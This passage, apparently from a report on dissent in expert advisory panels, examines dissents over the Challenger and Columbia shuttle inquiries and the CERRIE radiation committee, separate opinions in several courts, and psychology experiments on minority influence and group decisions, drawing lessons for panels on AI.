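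Australian governments avoided choosing between the rival recommendations on special schools. The Australian Department of Health's *Disability Royal Commission Progress Report 2025* (2025) puts the recommendation to phase the schools out and the one to keep them under a single heading about phasing them out, and gives both the status "Note". Noting a recommendation doesn't close any schools, so Sackville's side got most of what it wanted without any government having to agree with it. An even split on a panel tends to favour the status quo, but the governments might well have done the same after a four-to-two vote, because closing special schools would be expensive and many parents would object.

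### The physicist and the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. President Reagan appointed a commission of inquiry under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. Its best-known dissent came from one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, who had a Nobel Prize and a large public following. He disputed the estimated probability of a shuttle failure.

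Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Feynman checked the figures against experience. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman left out the early failures of new designs and thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature solid-fuel rockets, or slightly better than 1 in 100 with special care. The shuttle had two such boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

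The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time, which suggested that engineers were fixing the faults. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would still bring at least one surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on each mission, so 250,000 seconds is the equivalent of

250,000 ÷ 500 = 500 missions

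and the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. That didn't include faults that engineers already knew about and had not solved. For the engines, the other estimates he collected were these:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
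| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

So this was not simply a case of engineers against managers. The manufacturer's engineers were more than 30 times as optimistic as NASA's.

Feynman also explained how sensible people could fool themselves. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. Feynman wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

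The shuttle flew 110 more times after Challenger, and NASA lost one, Columbia, in 2003. With a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 110 flights is about 0.1%. With a risk of 1 in 100 it is

1 − 0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 67%

One accident is too little evidence to tell whether the risk was 1 in 100, 1 in 50 or 1 in 200, and NASA had redesigned the boosters in the meantime, which should have lowered the risk. But the managers' figure is no longer plausible.

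According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, Rogers tried to get Feynman to tone down his appendix to protect NASA from budget cuts, and Feynman threatened to resign unless the commission included it. Feynman says in his memoir that he instead asked Rogers to take his name off the report unless the appendix appeared unaltered and the commission dropped a tenth recommendation, which urged the country to go on supporting NASA. The commission printed the text as Appendix F in the second volume of its report and turned the recommendation into a "concluding thought".

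Feynman's appendix is closer to a long, blunt member statement than to a minority report, because he and the other members agreed about a good deal. Like him, the commission blamed the seal and NASA's attitude to safety. Motherboard credits him with recommending a halt to shuttle flights, but the appendix doesn't contain that recommendation. He asked NASA for realistic schedules and honest figures, and wrote that if the government would not support the programme on those terms, "then so be it".

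Feynman's fame clearly helped, because a threat to withdraw carries more weight when reporters will ask why. On the day the commission reported, The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour devoted its whole programme to the shuttle, including an interview with Feynman after the commission's news conference. When the magazine of Caltech, his university, printed his lecture about the inquiry (Feynman, 1987), it also offered readers copies of the appendix. By contrast, the night before the accident, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching Challenger. Their argument was good, but they were not famous, and their managers overruled them.

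### Seven members on the shuttle's return to flight

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight. NASA set up the Return to Flight Task Group to monitor its progress. The group's executive summary (2005) praised NASA for making few excuses and getting on with the work. At its last meeting, in June 2005, the group found that NASA had not completely met three of the 15 recommendations (*Panel*, Astronomy, 2005). NASA still launched Discovery the next month.

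The final report came out on 17 August, eight days after Discovery landed. Its annex of "Individual Member Observations" contains one entry by the former astronaut William Anders and another by seven members together. In the joint entry, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, objected that the group's method of judging recommendations one at a time might leave "an impression of accomplishment" that did not reflect the whole effort. They wrote that the effort "was not effectively led or managed". They accused NASA of setting unrealistic deadlines and cutting technical corners to meet them, according to Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005).

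This was a dispute about framing, like most of those on AI panels. The group's job was to go through a checklist, and a checklist has no item for the competence of the people in charge. The signers were well placed to notice this gap because two of them, Amy Donahue and Rosemary O'Leary, were scholars of public administration, and Dan Crippen had run the Congressional Budget Office. They might have had nowhere to raise the issue if a rule had confined dissents to the official charge.

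A large piece of foam came off the fuel tank during Discovery's launch, the same kind of failure that had destroyed Columbia, and NASA grounded the fleet for almost a year. This seemed to support the dissenters, but the main assessment deserves at least as much credit for the warning, because stopping debris from coming off the tank was one of the three recommendations that the whole group had marked as incomplete. The annex also offers an explanation of why the problem was still there after two and a half years.

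The annex came too late to affect the launch, and NASA grounded the fleet because of the foam. The seven members got some press attention. *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*, an article on Space.com, quoted their complaint that "lessons that should have been learned have not been". It described the annex as personal observations, which was accurate but made the seven's joint judgment sound rather minor.

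### CERRIE and the lawyers

In 2001 Michael Meacher, then Britain's environment minister, chose the 12 members of the Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE) to represent opposing views. The committee had to consider the danger from radioactive material that people swallow or inhale. Official risk models relied largely on data from atomic bomb survivors, who had received most of their radiation from outside the body. The members included people from the nuclear industry, environmental groups, universities and the national radiation protection board. Meacher said CERRIE was the first science committee of this kind that he knew of.

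The committee held 16 meetings and a three-day workshop, at a cost of about £445,000, according to Hansard (2004). Most members concluded that the official models were not badly wrong but that the uncertainty was large, in some cases more than tenfold in either direction. Richard Bramhall, of the Low Level Radiation Campaign, and Chris Busby, of the environmental consultancy Green Audit, thought the models understated the danger by a factor of at least 100. Nuclear Monitor (2004), a campaigners' newsletter, notes that both sides accepted that the official figures might be too low, though they disagreed about by how much and why.

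The main report recorded much disagreement. Almost half the committee thought new findings in cell biology already had implications for safety standards. On some questions the report described the views of "two members", evidently Bramhall and Busby. They also wanted a statement in their own words, and the committee agreed to include one.

The two dissenting members' statement never appeared, and the participants disagree about why. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, three months of negotiation over the wording ended when the two told the others to take their latest draft or nothing. The magazine also says, as The Times had reported, that government lawyers warned all 12 members that anyone could sue them for defamation if they published it. The committee said it left the statement out because the drafts did not adequately explain the disagreement, members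 could not be party to incorrect statements of fact, and some did not want to expose their employers to legal liability.

COMARE, CERRIE's parent committee on radiation and health, blamed the dissenters. Its *Ninth Report* (2004) says the two had agreed to the main report and then wrote a lengthy dissent, when the rules called for them to give their reasons point by point. The Low Level Radiation Campaign's *Minority Report of CERRIE* blames "last minute intimidation by Government lawyers". All of these accounts could be partly true. The letters may have frightened members who also thought the statement was wrong, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

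Because the committee published as a body, each member could be held legally liable for what Bramhall and Busby wrote, which gave any member who disliked the dissent a good reason to refuse to print it. The objection that the dissent contained errors of fact gave them another. Bramhall and Busby thought the majority had its facts wrong too, but only the majority could refuse to print the other side's text.

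Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman (2004) published their dissent anyway, as *CERRIE Minority Report 2004*, with help from a member of the committee's secretariat and a foreword by Meacher, who had by then left the government. Meacher complained that the official report failed to explain why members still disagreed. COMARE, which was unsympathetic to the dissenters, made a milder version of the same criticism. The minority report came out in September 2004, a month before the official one, at £25 a copy.

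On the science, the dissenters did badly. COMARE asked for two checks on the claim that the true risk was hundreds of times higher:

1. Mark Little and Monty Charles compared bomb survivors with three groups who had taken in large amounts of radioactive material: workers at the Sellafield and Mayak nuclear plants and villagers along Russia's Techa River. Their central estimates of the leukaemia risk ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 times that of the survivors. The highest upper limit was 14.3 times.
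2. Gerry Kendall started from a calculation that natural alpha radiation and similar types cause about 16% of fatal childhood leukaemia and related cancers. If the risk were six times higher, that radiation alone would account for almost every case. At 100 times, it would cause 16 times as many deaths as actually occur.

Bramhall and Busby could answer the second argument, because they believed that living things had adapted to natural radioactive substances but not to artificial ones, so a calculation about natural radiation would miss the danger. This answer works less well against the first argument, because plutonium is artificial. Little and Charles could not separate internal from external doses for the Sellafield workers, but COMARE judged the data from Mayak and the Techa River good enough to rule out a factor of several hundred.

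The government showed little sympathy. In July 2004, after members had criticised the unfinished report by email, the environment minister Elliot Morley called it regrettable that they had pre-empted publication (Hansard 2004). When a member of the House of Lords later asked what action would follow, a health minister pointed out that COMARE had endorsed CERRIE's conclusions (Hansard). The Health Protection Agency, which took over radiation protection in 2005, still held that the data did not support claims that risk had been grossly underestimated.

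The dissenters may have had some effect on news coverage. *Nuclear plant radiation may be 10 times previous estimates* (2004), a story on the website Resilience, put the top of the committee's range in its headline, although the range went down to almost zero. After a month of publicity for a factor of 100, a factor of ten may have seemed moderate.

COMARE concluded that CERRIE had brought out controversial issues very well but had failed to produce consensus. It preferred an earlier exercise for the food regulator, which had only set out the areas of disagreement and the research that might resolve them. CERRIE's members had to describe their differences and also try to overcome them, and they fought over the text that was meant to do both.

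### Did better arguments win?

The table gives a rough judgment on each dissent. "Unclear" usually means that the dispute was about values or that nobody has the evidence to settle it.

| Dissent | Did the dissenters get what they wanted? | Better argument? | Convenient for the government? | Famous author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor Law, 4 members | Not in 1909, partly by 1948 | Unclear | Not in 1909 | Yes |
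| Warnock on surrogacy, 2 | Mostly | Unclear | Probably | No |
| Warnock on embryos, 3 and 4 | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Long-term care, 2 | In England only | Unclear | In England only | No |
| Special schools, 3 against 3 | Those for keeping them, by default | Unclear | Yes, for keeping them | No |
| Challenger, 1 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Return to flight, 7 | No | Probably, on management | No | No |
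| CERRIE, 2 | No | No, on the size of the risk | No | No, but a former minister helped |

The results best fit the explanation that governments adopt the dissents that are convenient to them, but almost anything a government adopts looks convenient afterwards. Long-term care is the only case in which two governments responded differently to the same dissent, and they differed in more than one way, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of convenience.

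Fame seems to affect how many people read a dissent more than what officials do about it. The Webbs were famous in 1909 but still failed to persuade the government. Feynman published his appendix and appeared on television, yet the board that investigated Columbia 17 years later found that NASA had again grown used to a fault, this time foam hitting the shuttle, because earlier flights had survived it.

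CERRIE is the clearest example of a weak argument losing. A strong argument might have lost too, because any British government would have been reluctant to announce that its nuclear safety limits were wrong by a factor of 100.

The 2005 annex comes closest to being a dissent that was right, unwelcome and written by people without much public standing, so it is the best test of what a good argument can do by itself. There is little sign that it changed anything at NASA.

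## What do dissenting opinions in courts achieve?

Judges have published signed dissents for centuries, but later judges seldom cite them. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) examined 206 US Supreme Court cases with a single dissenting opinion and found that the Court never cited 175 of those dissents again. Judges who defend the practice usually point to other effects, such as a better majority opinion or a change in the law decades later. A dissent on an advisory panel is probably more likely to improve the majority's report than to change the law decades later.

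### Four courts and their rules

The right to dissent at the US Supreme Court is a custom. Each justice originally gave a separate opinion. John Marshall, chief justice from 1801 to 1835, replaced these separate opinions with a single opinion for the Court, but each justice kept the right to write separately, as Ginsburg (2007) explained in *The Role of Dissenting Opinions*.

The statute of the International Court of Justice entitles any judge to deliver a separate opinion when a judgment isn't unanimous, and the European Convention on Human Rights gives judges of the European Court of Human Rights the same right. The human rights court's rules also allow a "bare statement of dissent", which records a judge's disagreement without giving reasons.

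The Court of Justice of the European Union issues one judgment in each case. Readers learn which judges sat on the case, but not how they voted or whether they disagreed.

All three international courts deliberate in secret under similarly worded rules, so secrecy doesn't explain the difference between them. Judges at the first two treat secrecy as protecting the discussion and still publish votes and opinions. The EU court keeps the votes secret too. An AI panel could therefore keep its meetings confidential and still publish dissents, as the National Academies have done.

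The EU court offers a partial substitute for dissents. In cases that raise new points of law, an advocate general, who is a member of the court but not one of the judges, publishes a reasoned opinion before the judges rule. Maurice Lagrange, who drafted the court's original statute, recalled that French negotiators proposed the office partly to compensate for the ban on dissents. If the judges then decide differently, readers can compare the two arguments. But the advocate general writes before the judgment exists and so can't point out mistakes in it.

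### What judges hope to achieve

Ruth Bader Ginsburg's main example of a useful dissent was Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent from her 1996 opinion ending the Virginia Military Institute's ban on women. She thought her published opinion was "ever so much better than my first draft" because Scalia had attacked the draft in his dissent. In another case, she wrote a dissent for herself and one colleague that persuaded enough other justices to become the opinion of the Court. Louis Brandeis, a justice from 1916 to 1939, sometimes withdrew a dissent after the majority made changes. Some of the most effective dissents may therefore never be published as dissents.

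The best-known argument for dissents is that they may win acceptance later. In *The Supreme Court of the United States* (1928), Charles Evans Hughes, a former justice who later became chief justice, called a dissent in a top court an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day" and listed several dissents that had become law. William Brennan, another justice, gave the example of John Marshall Harlan, who alone opposed racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896. The Court came to agree with him in 1954.

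One of Hughes's own examples is less encouraging. In 1870 the Court ruled four to three against a law that made paper money legal tender. President Grant then filled two vacancies, and the new justices joined the three dissenters to reverse the decision. Hughes counts this as a victory for dissent, but elsewhere he lists the reversal among the Court's "self-inflicted wounds", because it shook public respect for the Court. The dissenters won because the membership changed, and Hughes gives no evidence that they persuaded anyone in the original majority.

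Some dissents are meant for the legislature. In 2007 the Court rejected a pay discrimination claim by Lilly Ledbetter, a manager at a tyre plant, because she had filed it too late. Ginsburg read her dissent aloud in court and invited Congress to change the law. The House of Representatives passed a bill two months later, but the White House threatened a veto. A new president signed a similar bill in January 2009. As with the British dissent on long-term care, the outcome depended on who was in power as well as on the argument.

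Brennan thought dissents also limit the damage that a majority can do. In *In Defense of Dissents* (Brennan, 1986), he argued that a dissenter can emphasise the limits of a decision that goes further than it needs to. Cockle Legal Briefs, a legal printing firm, quotes his claim that dissent keeps the majority "accountable for the rationale and consequences of its decision". But even repeated dissent may not persuade a court. Brennan repeatedly dissented on the ground that the death penalty is always unconstitutional, and the Court has never adopted that view.

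The main objection is that dissents weaken a court's authority. Hughes conceded this ("Undoubtedly, they do") but thought that a merely formal unanimity was worse, because public confidence ultimately depends on the judges' independence. William Howard Taft, chief justice in the 1920s, preferred to stand by the Court rather than record his own disagreement, and 84% of its opinions under him were unanimous. Opinion has since moved towards Hughes. Creamer and Jain write in *Separate Judicial Speech* that many people in the United States now think judges who speak separately add to the courts' legitimacy. But Bumatay (2024), a federal appeals judge who had written more than 50 dissents, wondered in *The Value of Dissent* whether he was shaping the law or adding to the country's divisions.

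### Why judges who disagree often stay quiet

Political scientist Lee Epstein, economist William Landes and Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, proposed a model in which a judge dissents only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The benefits are influence, reputation and the satisfaction of speaking one's mind. But writing a dissent takes time and annoys colleagues, who have to revise their own opinion in reply and may be less willing to support the dissenter in later cases. Epstein, Landes and Posner call the resulting reluctance "dissent aversion".

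They illustrate it with an imaginary appeals court. Five of its 12 judges owe their jobs to Republican presidents and seven to Democratic ones, and the court hears cases in random panels of three. Judges from different parties disagree in 40% of cases, and an outnumbered judge who disagrees dissents a quarter of the time. About 80% of panels contain judges from both parties, so the share of cases with a published dissent is

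0.80 × 0.40 × 0.25 ≈ 8%

Leaving out the last factor shows that the judges disagree in 32% of cases, but three-quarters of those disagreements are never published. Readers can't distinguish these cases from ones in which all three judges agreed.

The real figures come from 1,025 published appeals court opinions from 1989 to 1991 and 446 Supreme Court opinions from three terms (1963, 1980 and 1990). The Supreme Court citations in the table are for cases with one dissenting opinion.

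| | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a dissent | About 60% | About 8% |
| Average majority opinion, no dissent | 3,362 words | 3,354 words |
| Average majority opinion, one dissent | 4,006 words | 4,733 words |
| Later citations of the majority opinion by the same court | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| Later citations of the dissent by the same court | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The appeals courts' 8% dissent rate matches the imaginary court's, but this doesn't show that real judges suppress three-quarters of their disagreements, because other assumptions could produce the same figure. If unpublished decisions are included, the appeals courts' rate is below 3%.

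Nine Supreme Court justices have more chances to disagree than three appeals judges do. By one study's estimate, this would only about double the dissent rate, but the Supreme Court's rate is at least seven times as high. The study attributes much of the remaining gap to dissenting being less of a burden for justices, who each write eight to ten majority opinions a year, compared with about 54 for an appeals judge. However, the Supreme Court also chooses its cases, many of them because lower courts have already disagreed, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much more reluctant appeals judges are to dissent.

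The evidence on workload is better. Across the 12 regional appeals courts from 1990 to 2006, a 10% heavier caseload went with about 7% fewer dissents. When Congress divided the Fifth Circuit in the early 1980s, its dissent rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%. On closer examination, the growing caseload explained the fall and the smaller number of judges did not. The smaller court had been expected to have fewer dissents because its judges would sit together more often and have more reason to avoid quarrels.

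If experts on advisory panels behave like judges, a hurried panel, such as the UN's AI panel, will record less of its disagreement than a slow one.

### What the majority does in reply

Epstein and colleagues found that a dissent in an appeals court adds about 1,380 words to the majority opinion, after adjusting for the type of case and the court's workload. (Their raw figures show a 41% increase, although their introduction says about 20%.) At the Supreme Court, a single dissent adds about 1,000 words if the majority mentions it; otherwise, the effect is too small to distinguish from chance.

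This fits Ginsburg's account, since majorities do seem to spend effort answering dissents, but it doesn't show that their opinions get better. A longer opinion may be more careful or just more defensive, and difficult cases tend to produce both dissents and long opinions.

Citations are a rather harsh test of dissents. Lower courts have to follow the majority, so they have little reason to cite the losing side, and a dissent that persuades Congress may never appear in another judgment. An appeals court dissent can also attract the Supreme Court's attention. The justices agreed to hear 9.0% of appeals when a lower-court judge had dissented and 1.7% when none had. Some of that gap must reflect harder cases, which the comparison doesn't adjust for. The sample also contained only 80 appeals court dissents, and *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2013), a later book by the same authors, added another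 422.

The paper also suggests that the objections published in dissents are mostly ones that the majority felt able to ignore. A judge who can show that the majority has distorted the facts or the law can threaten to say so in a dissent, and the majority will usually compromise to avoid the embarrassment. If the same happens on expert panels, dissent annexes contain a disproportionate share of weak arguments.

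In the Supreme Court's terms from 1969 to 1985, at least one justice changed sides between the first vote and the final opinion in 36.6% of cases. Justice Byron White moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he had started in the minority, but went the other way in only 3.3%. He may have found the majority's arguments better, or he may not have thought a dissent was worth the effort.

### Does a split vote make a ruling harder to accept?

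Political scientists have tested the worry that dissent weakens a court's authority by telling people about a ruling and varying the reported vote. In a finding that supports Taft, James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott reported in 2009 that people were more willing to accept a US Supreme Court decision when it was unanimous, even if their politics inclined them against it.

In a survey experiment published in 2014, Michael Salamone found that division on the US Supreme Court can make a ruling more acceptable to people who dislike it, depending on the issue. His explanation is that a dissent suggests the procedure was fair, because the losers can see that someone argued their side.

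Effects in opposite directions are easy to miss in an average. Suppose that 60% of the public likes a ruling and 40% dislikes it, and that a dissent lowers acceptance by five percentage points in the first group and raises it by five in the second. Overall acceptance falls by just one point:

(0.6 × −5) + (0.4 × 5) = −1

(The numbers are invented.) A government adviser would want to know about both groups, because the people who dislike a decision are most likely to resist it.

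These experiments are only a rough guide to expert panels. People have to obey a court whether or not it persuades them, and they may see a 5–4 vote on abortion as a result of politics rather than evidence about the right answer. When scientists disagree about a probability, their disagreement is evidence about that probability, so readers may reasonably trust the majority's figure less.

### The judicial trilemma

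The legal scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in 2017 that an international court can fully have at most two of three things:

- independence, meaning that judges decide cases on the facts and the law
- accountability, mainly through governments' power to decide whether a judge gets another term
- transparency, meaning that outsiders can see how each judge voted

Dunoff and Pollack argue that a judge has a reason to avoid offending a government that can both see the judge's votes and end the judge's career. A court can remove this pressure by hiding the votes or making terms non-renewable. Their argument is based partly on interviews with 19 current and former judges, along with court officials.

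| Court | Judges' terms | Are votes public? | What the design sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice of the EU | Six years, renewable | No | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Yes | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Yes | Some independence |

Dunoff and Pollack claim only that the design in the last row puts pressure on judges, not that the judges give in to governments. Hiding names doesn't fully protect judges. Members of the World Trade Organization's appeals body expressed individual opinions anonymously, but in 2016 the United States still blocked a South Korean member's reappointment because it objected to decisions he had taken part in.

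Guim (2017) extended the argument to national courts, whose designers face the same choice. The US Supreme Court fits the argument, since its justices have public votes and life tenure but little accountability. Gleider Hernández objected that the theory relied too much on American ideas about courts. De Búrca (2017) reports in *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* that Hernández wanted to add a fourth value, the court's collective authority. Taft cared about this value most.

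The trilemma applies to some AI panels more than others. On the *International AI Safety Report*'s expert panel, a member who disagreed with the government that nominated them might well have kept quiet, knowing that an objection could be published beside the name of their country, as Ciarán Seoighe's was. An academic whom nobody can remove from a National Academies committee has less to fear, at least from the government.

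### Minority views without names

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, publishes dissenting arguments but not the dissenters' names. Under its charter, panels of members should seek consensus. If they fail, a majority decides, and the decision can include dissenting views. In its 2021 ruling on Donald Trump's suspension, for example, "a minority" of the Board wanted users who seek reinstatement to recognise their wrongdoing first.

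Meta's Oversight Board issues both binding rulings and non-binding advice, and it did both in a February 2024 case. Someone had edited real footage of President Biden so that he seemed to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos that AI had altered to make people appear to say things they hadn't said. This clip was edited without AI and didn't make Biden appear to say anything, so the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave it up. But it also called the rule incoherent and advised Meta to extend it and rely more on labels.

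The Board's decision on the individual post was binding, but it changed nothing because the video stayed up. Meta was free to refuse the Board's policy recommendations, but two months later it announced that it would label a wider range of altered content. Advice can evidently have more effect than a binding ruling when the recipient is willing to take it.

### How far does the comparison with panels go?

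A court has to decide the case in front of it, so when the judges disagree about who should win, at least one of them has a result to dissent from. A panel can leave out the disputed question, as the IPCC did with melting ice sheets, and a member who wants to dissent then has to object to the omission.

A court dissent is also much more likely to find readers than a panel's dissent. The same legal question may come up many times, and each time a lawyer is paid to find any argument that might help, including one in an old dissent. Nobody has a comparable reason to search the appendices of a panel that disbanded years ago. Writing a dissent for future readers makes more sense when a panel has successors, as in the National Academies' series on radiation or the UN's annual reports on AI, but even then a new panel can ignore its predecessor's dissents. If a dissent about AI took 58 years to prevail,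 as Harlan's did, the systems it concerned would no longer be in use.

Panel dissenters have one advantage over judges, because later evidence can support them without anyone's vote, as happened with Edward Radford's dissent on radiation. A judge who dissents on what a constitution means usually has to wait for new judges to join the court.

One common argument for judges to dissent sparingly is weaker for advisory panels. Ginsburg quotes Brandeis's view that it is usually more important for a rule of law to "be settled than that it be settled right". People who draft contracts or pay taxes need to know the rule, even if it isn't the best one. A settled estimate of AI risk is much less useful to a minister if it is wrong. But visible disagreement could harm a panel more than a court, because a court's ruling is binding even at five votes to four, whereas a panel has only its credibility.

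It is hard to say whether panel members would be more or less reluctant to dissent than judges. Experts who never have to work together again have less reason to avoid conflict, but in a small field, the colleagues they annoy may later review their papers and grant applications. Federal judges also have life tenure and clerks to help draft their opinions. A panel member usually has neither, and may have to write a dissent in the evenings after another job.

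## Does dissent change what a group decides or what readers believe?

A dissent can affect both the colleagues who hear it before they decide and the readers who read it afterwards, and the two effects can differ. Suppose a panel member objects to five passages in a draft. If her colleagues rewrite four of them and she publishes an annex about the fifth, her objections have improved the report, but readers of the annex may conclude that the panel was badly split. If her colleagues ignore all five objections, the annex may still keep a reader from trusting a weak finding.

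Psychologists have studied both effects, mostly with students and volunteers. Dissent usually makes groups think harder and sometimes makes them decide better. Even a little dissent can make readers think experts are more divided than they are.

### Can a minority change a majority's mind?

In 1969 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six women and asked them to name the colour. Two women in each group were secretly working for the experimenters. In some groups they called every slide green, and in others they called two-thirds green and the rest blue. tutor2u's *Minority Influence*, a set of study notes, gives the sample as 172 women.

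In *Minority Influence*, Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016) review this experiment and a 1976 follow-up in which some participants faced a majority of four. The table shows how often the real participants answered "green".

| Who called the slides green? | 1969 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of six, every time | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Two of six, some of the time | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Four of six, every time | Not tested | 40.16% |
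| Four of six, some of the time | Not tested | 12.07% |
| Nobody (control group) | 0.25% | 1.22% |

In the first study, the pair who never wavered swayed about one answer in 12. This is a small effect for a third of the group, and a consistent majority had four times as much influence. More surprisingly, when participants later judged a series of shades between blue and green alone, those who had faced the consistent pair started calling the shades green sooner than the control group did. The majority had no such effect. Moscovici concluded that people go along with a majority in public without believing it, whereas a consistent minority changes what they privately think.

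Moscovici then tried to show that a minority could change perception. After looking at blue, people see a yellow-orange afterimage on a white screen, and after looking at green they see a red-purple afterimage. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) had a confederate call blue slides green, and found that participants' afterimages moved towards red-purple if they thought the confederate's view was in the minority.

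Later experiments cast doubt on this result. One team found the same shift when the confederate represented a majority, and another found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. In 1995 Robin Martin pointed out that the original blue slide contained a lot of green light, so anyone who looked at it harder would see more green. When he used a pure blue slide, the afterimages shifted the other way. The confederate's odd answer had probably just made people pay more attention. For a panel, closer attention might be more useful than persuasion, since the confederates were wrong about the colour.

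The broader evidence supports about half of Moscovici's theory. In 1994 Wendy Wood and colleagues combined 97 experiments on minority influence. As Butera and colleagues summarise the results, minorities had more effect on private and indirect measures of opinion than on what people said openly. But majorities changed private opinions too, which Moscovici had not predicted.

It is risky to apply these findings to experts, for two reasons. First, *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) points out that researchers often define a minority as people with no special competence or status, but Edward Radford was chairing his committee when he dissented on radiation in 1980. Second, Gabriel Mugny found in 1984 that a minority lost even its private influence once he told participants that the task involved optical illusions, which let them assume the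 minority had made a mistake. Members of an AI panel may find it just as easy to dismiss a colleague's unusual forecast, because they know that forecasts about AI are often wrong.

### Does it matter whether the dissenter is sincere?

A panel whose members all agree could ask one of them to argue the other side. The Catholic Church did this from 1587, when it introduced a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that pretended dissent works as well as real dissent, and describes two tests of this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

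In the first test, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The experimenters had written all the messages in advance. Every participant favoured a low sum. Some read arguments for a high sum from a person who apparently believed them, and others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. When participants listed their thoughts about the case afterwards, those who had faced a sincere dissenter weighed both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the opinion they already held.

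*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either didn't know the devil's advocate's real opinion, knew that she disagreed with the position she was assigned, or knew that she agreed with it. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who had heard the sincere dissenter suggested more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had heard any of the devil's advocates.

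The result for the third kind of advocate is the strangest, because she believed what she was arguing, everybody knew it, and she used the same script as the sincere dissenter. The only difference was that someone had asked her to argue it. Nemeth suggests that people see an assigned critic as an actor who shows no courage and can't be persuaded.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), however, cites two reviews in which devil's advocates improved group decisions. Both findings could be right if a pretend critic is better than none but worse than a real one. Nemeth and colleagues also measured the number and quality of people's ideas, and a group with many good ideas can still choose the wrong one.

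If Nemeth is right, panels that appoint members to represent a side may lose some of the benefit of disagreement. On Germany's AI commission, for instance, colleagues could easily have thought an expert nominated by the Left was playing a part, even when she believed what she was saying. Nobody seems to have tested this on a real panel.

### Groups whose members know different things

Members of an expert panel are supposed to know different things, which is the main reason to have a panel. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied this situation by asking groups of three students to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Each candidate had ten traits, some good and some bad, and candidate C was clearly the best. But the experimenters gave each member only part of this information, selected so that C looked worse than the others.

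| | Candidate C | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Traits that all three members knew | 1 good, 3 bad | 4 good |
| Traits that only one member knew | 6 good, two per member | 6 bad, two per member |
| What each member saw | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| What the group knew altogether | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Each student studied the traits, named a favourite and handed back the information sheet. The experimenters then grouped the students so that some groups agreed on a favourite from the start and others didn't. They told every group that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew things the others did not. The groups had to reach a unanimous decision. The results cover 135 groups.

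| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

The second row is the most interesting because nobody in those groups began with the right answer. Disagreement seems to have helped by prolonging the discussion. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one group that agreed, the members named their favourites, saw that these matched and stopped without exchanging any facts.

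However, the evidence that disagreement helps without a right answer comes from few cases. Two of the 28 groups that agreed chose C, compared with 12 of the 46 in the second row, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). If one more of the groups that agreed had chosen C, the same test would have given p ≈ 0.11, which is not significant by the usual standard. There is much stronger evidence that having a member who preferred C helps.

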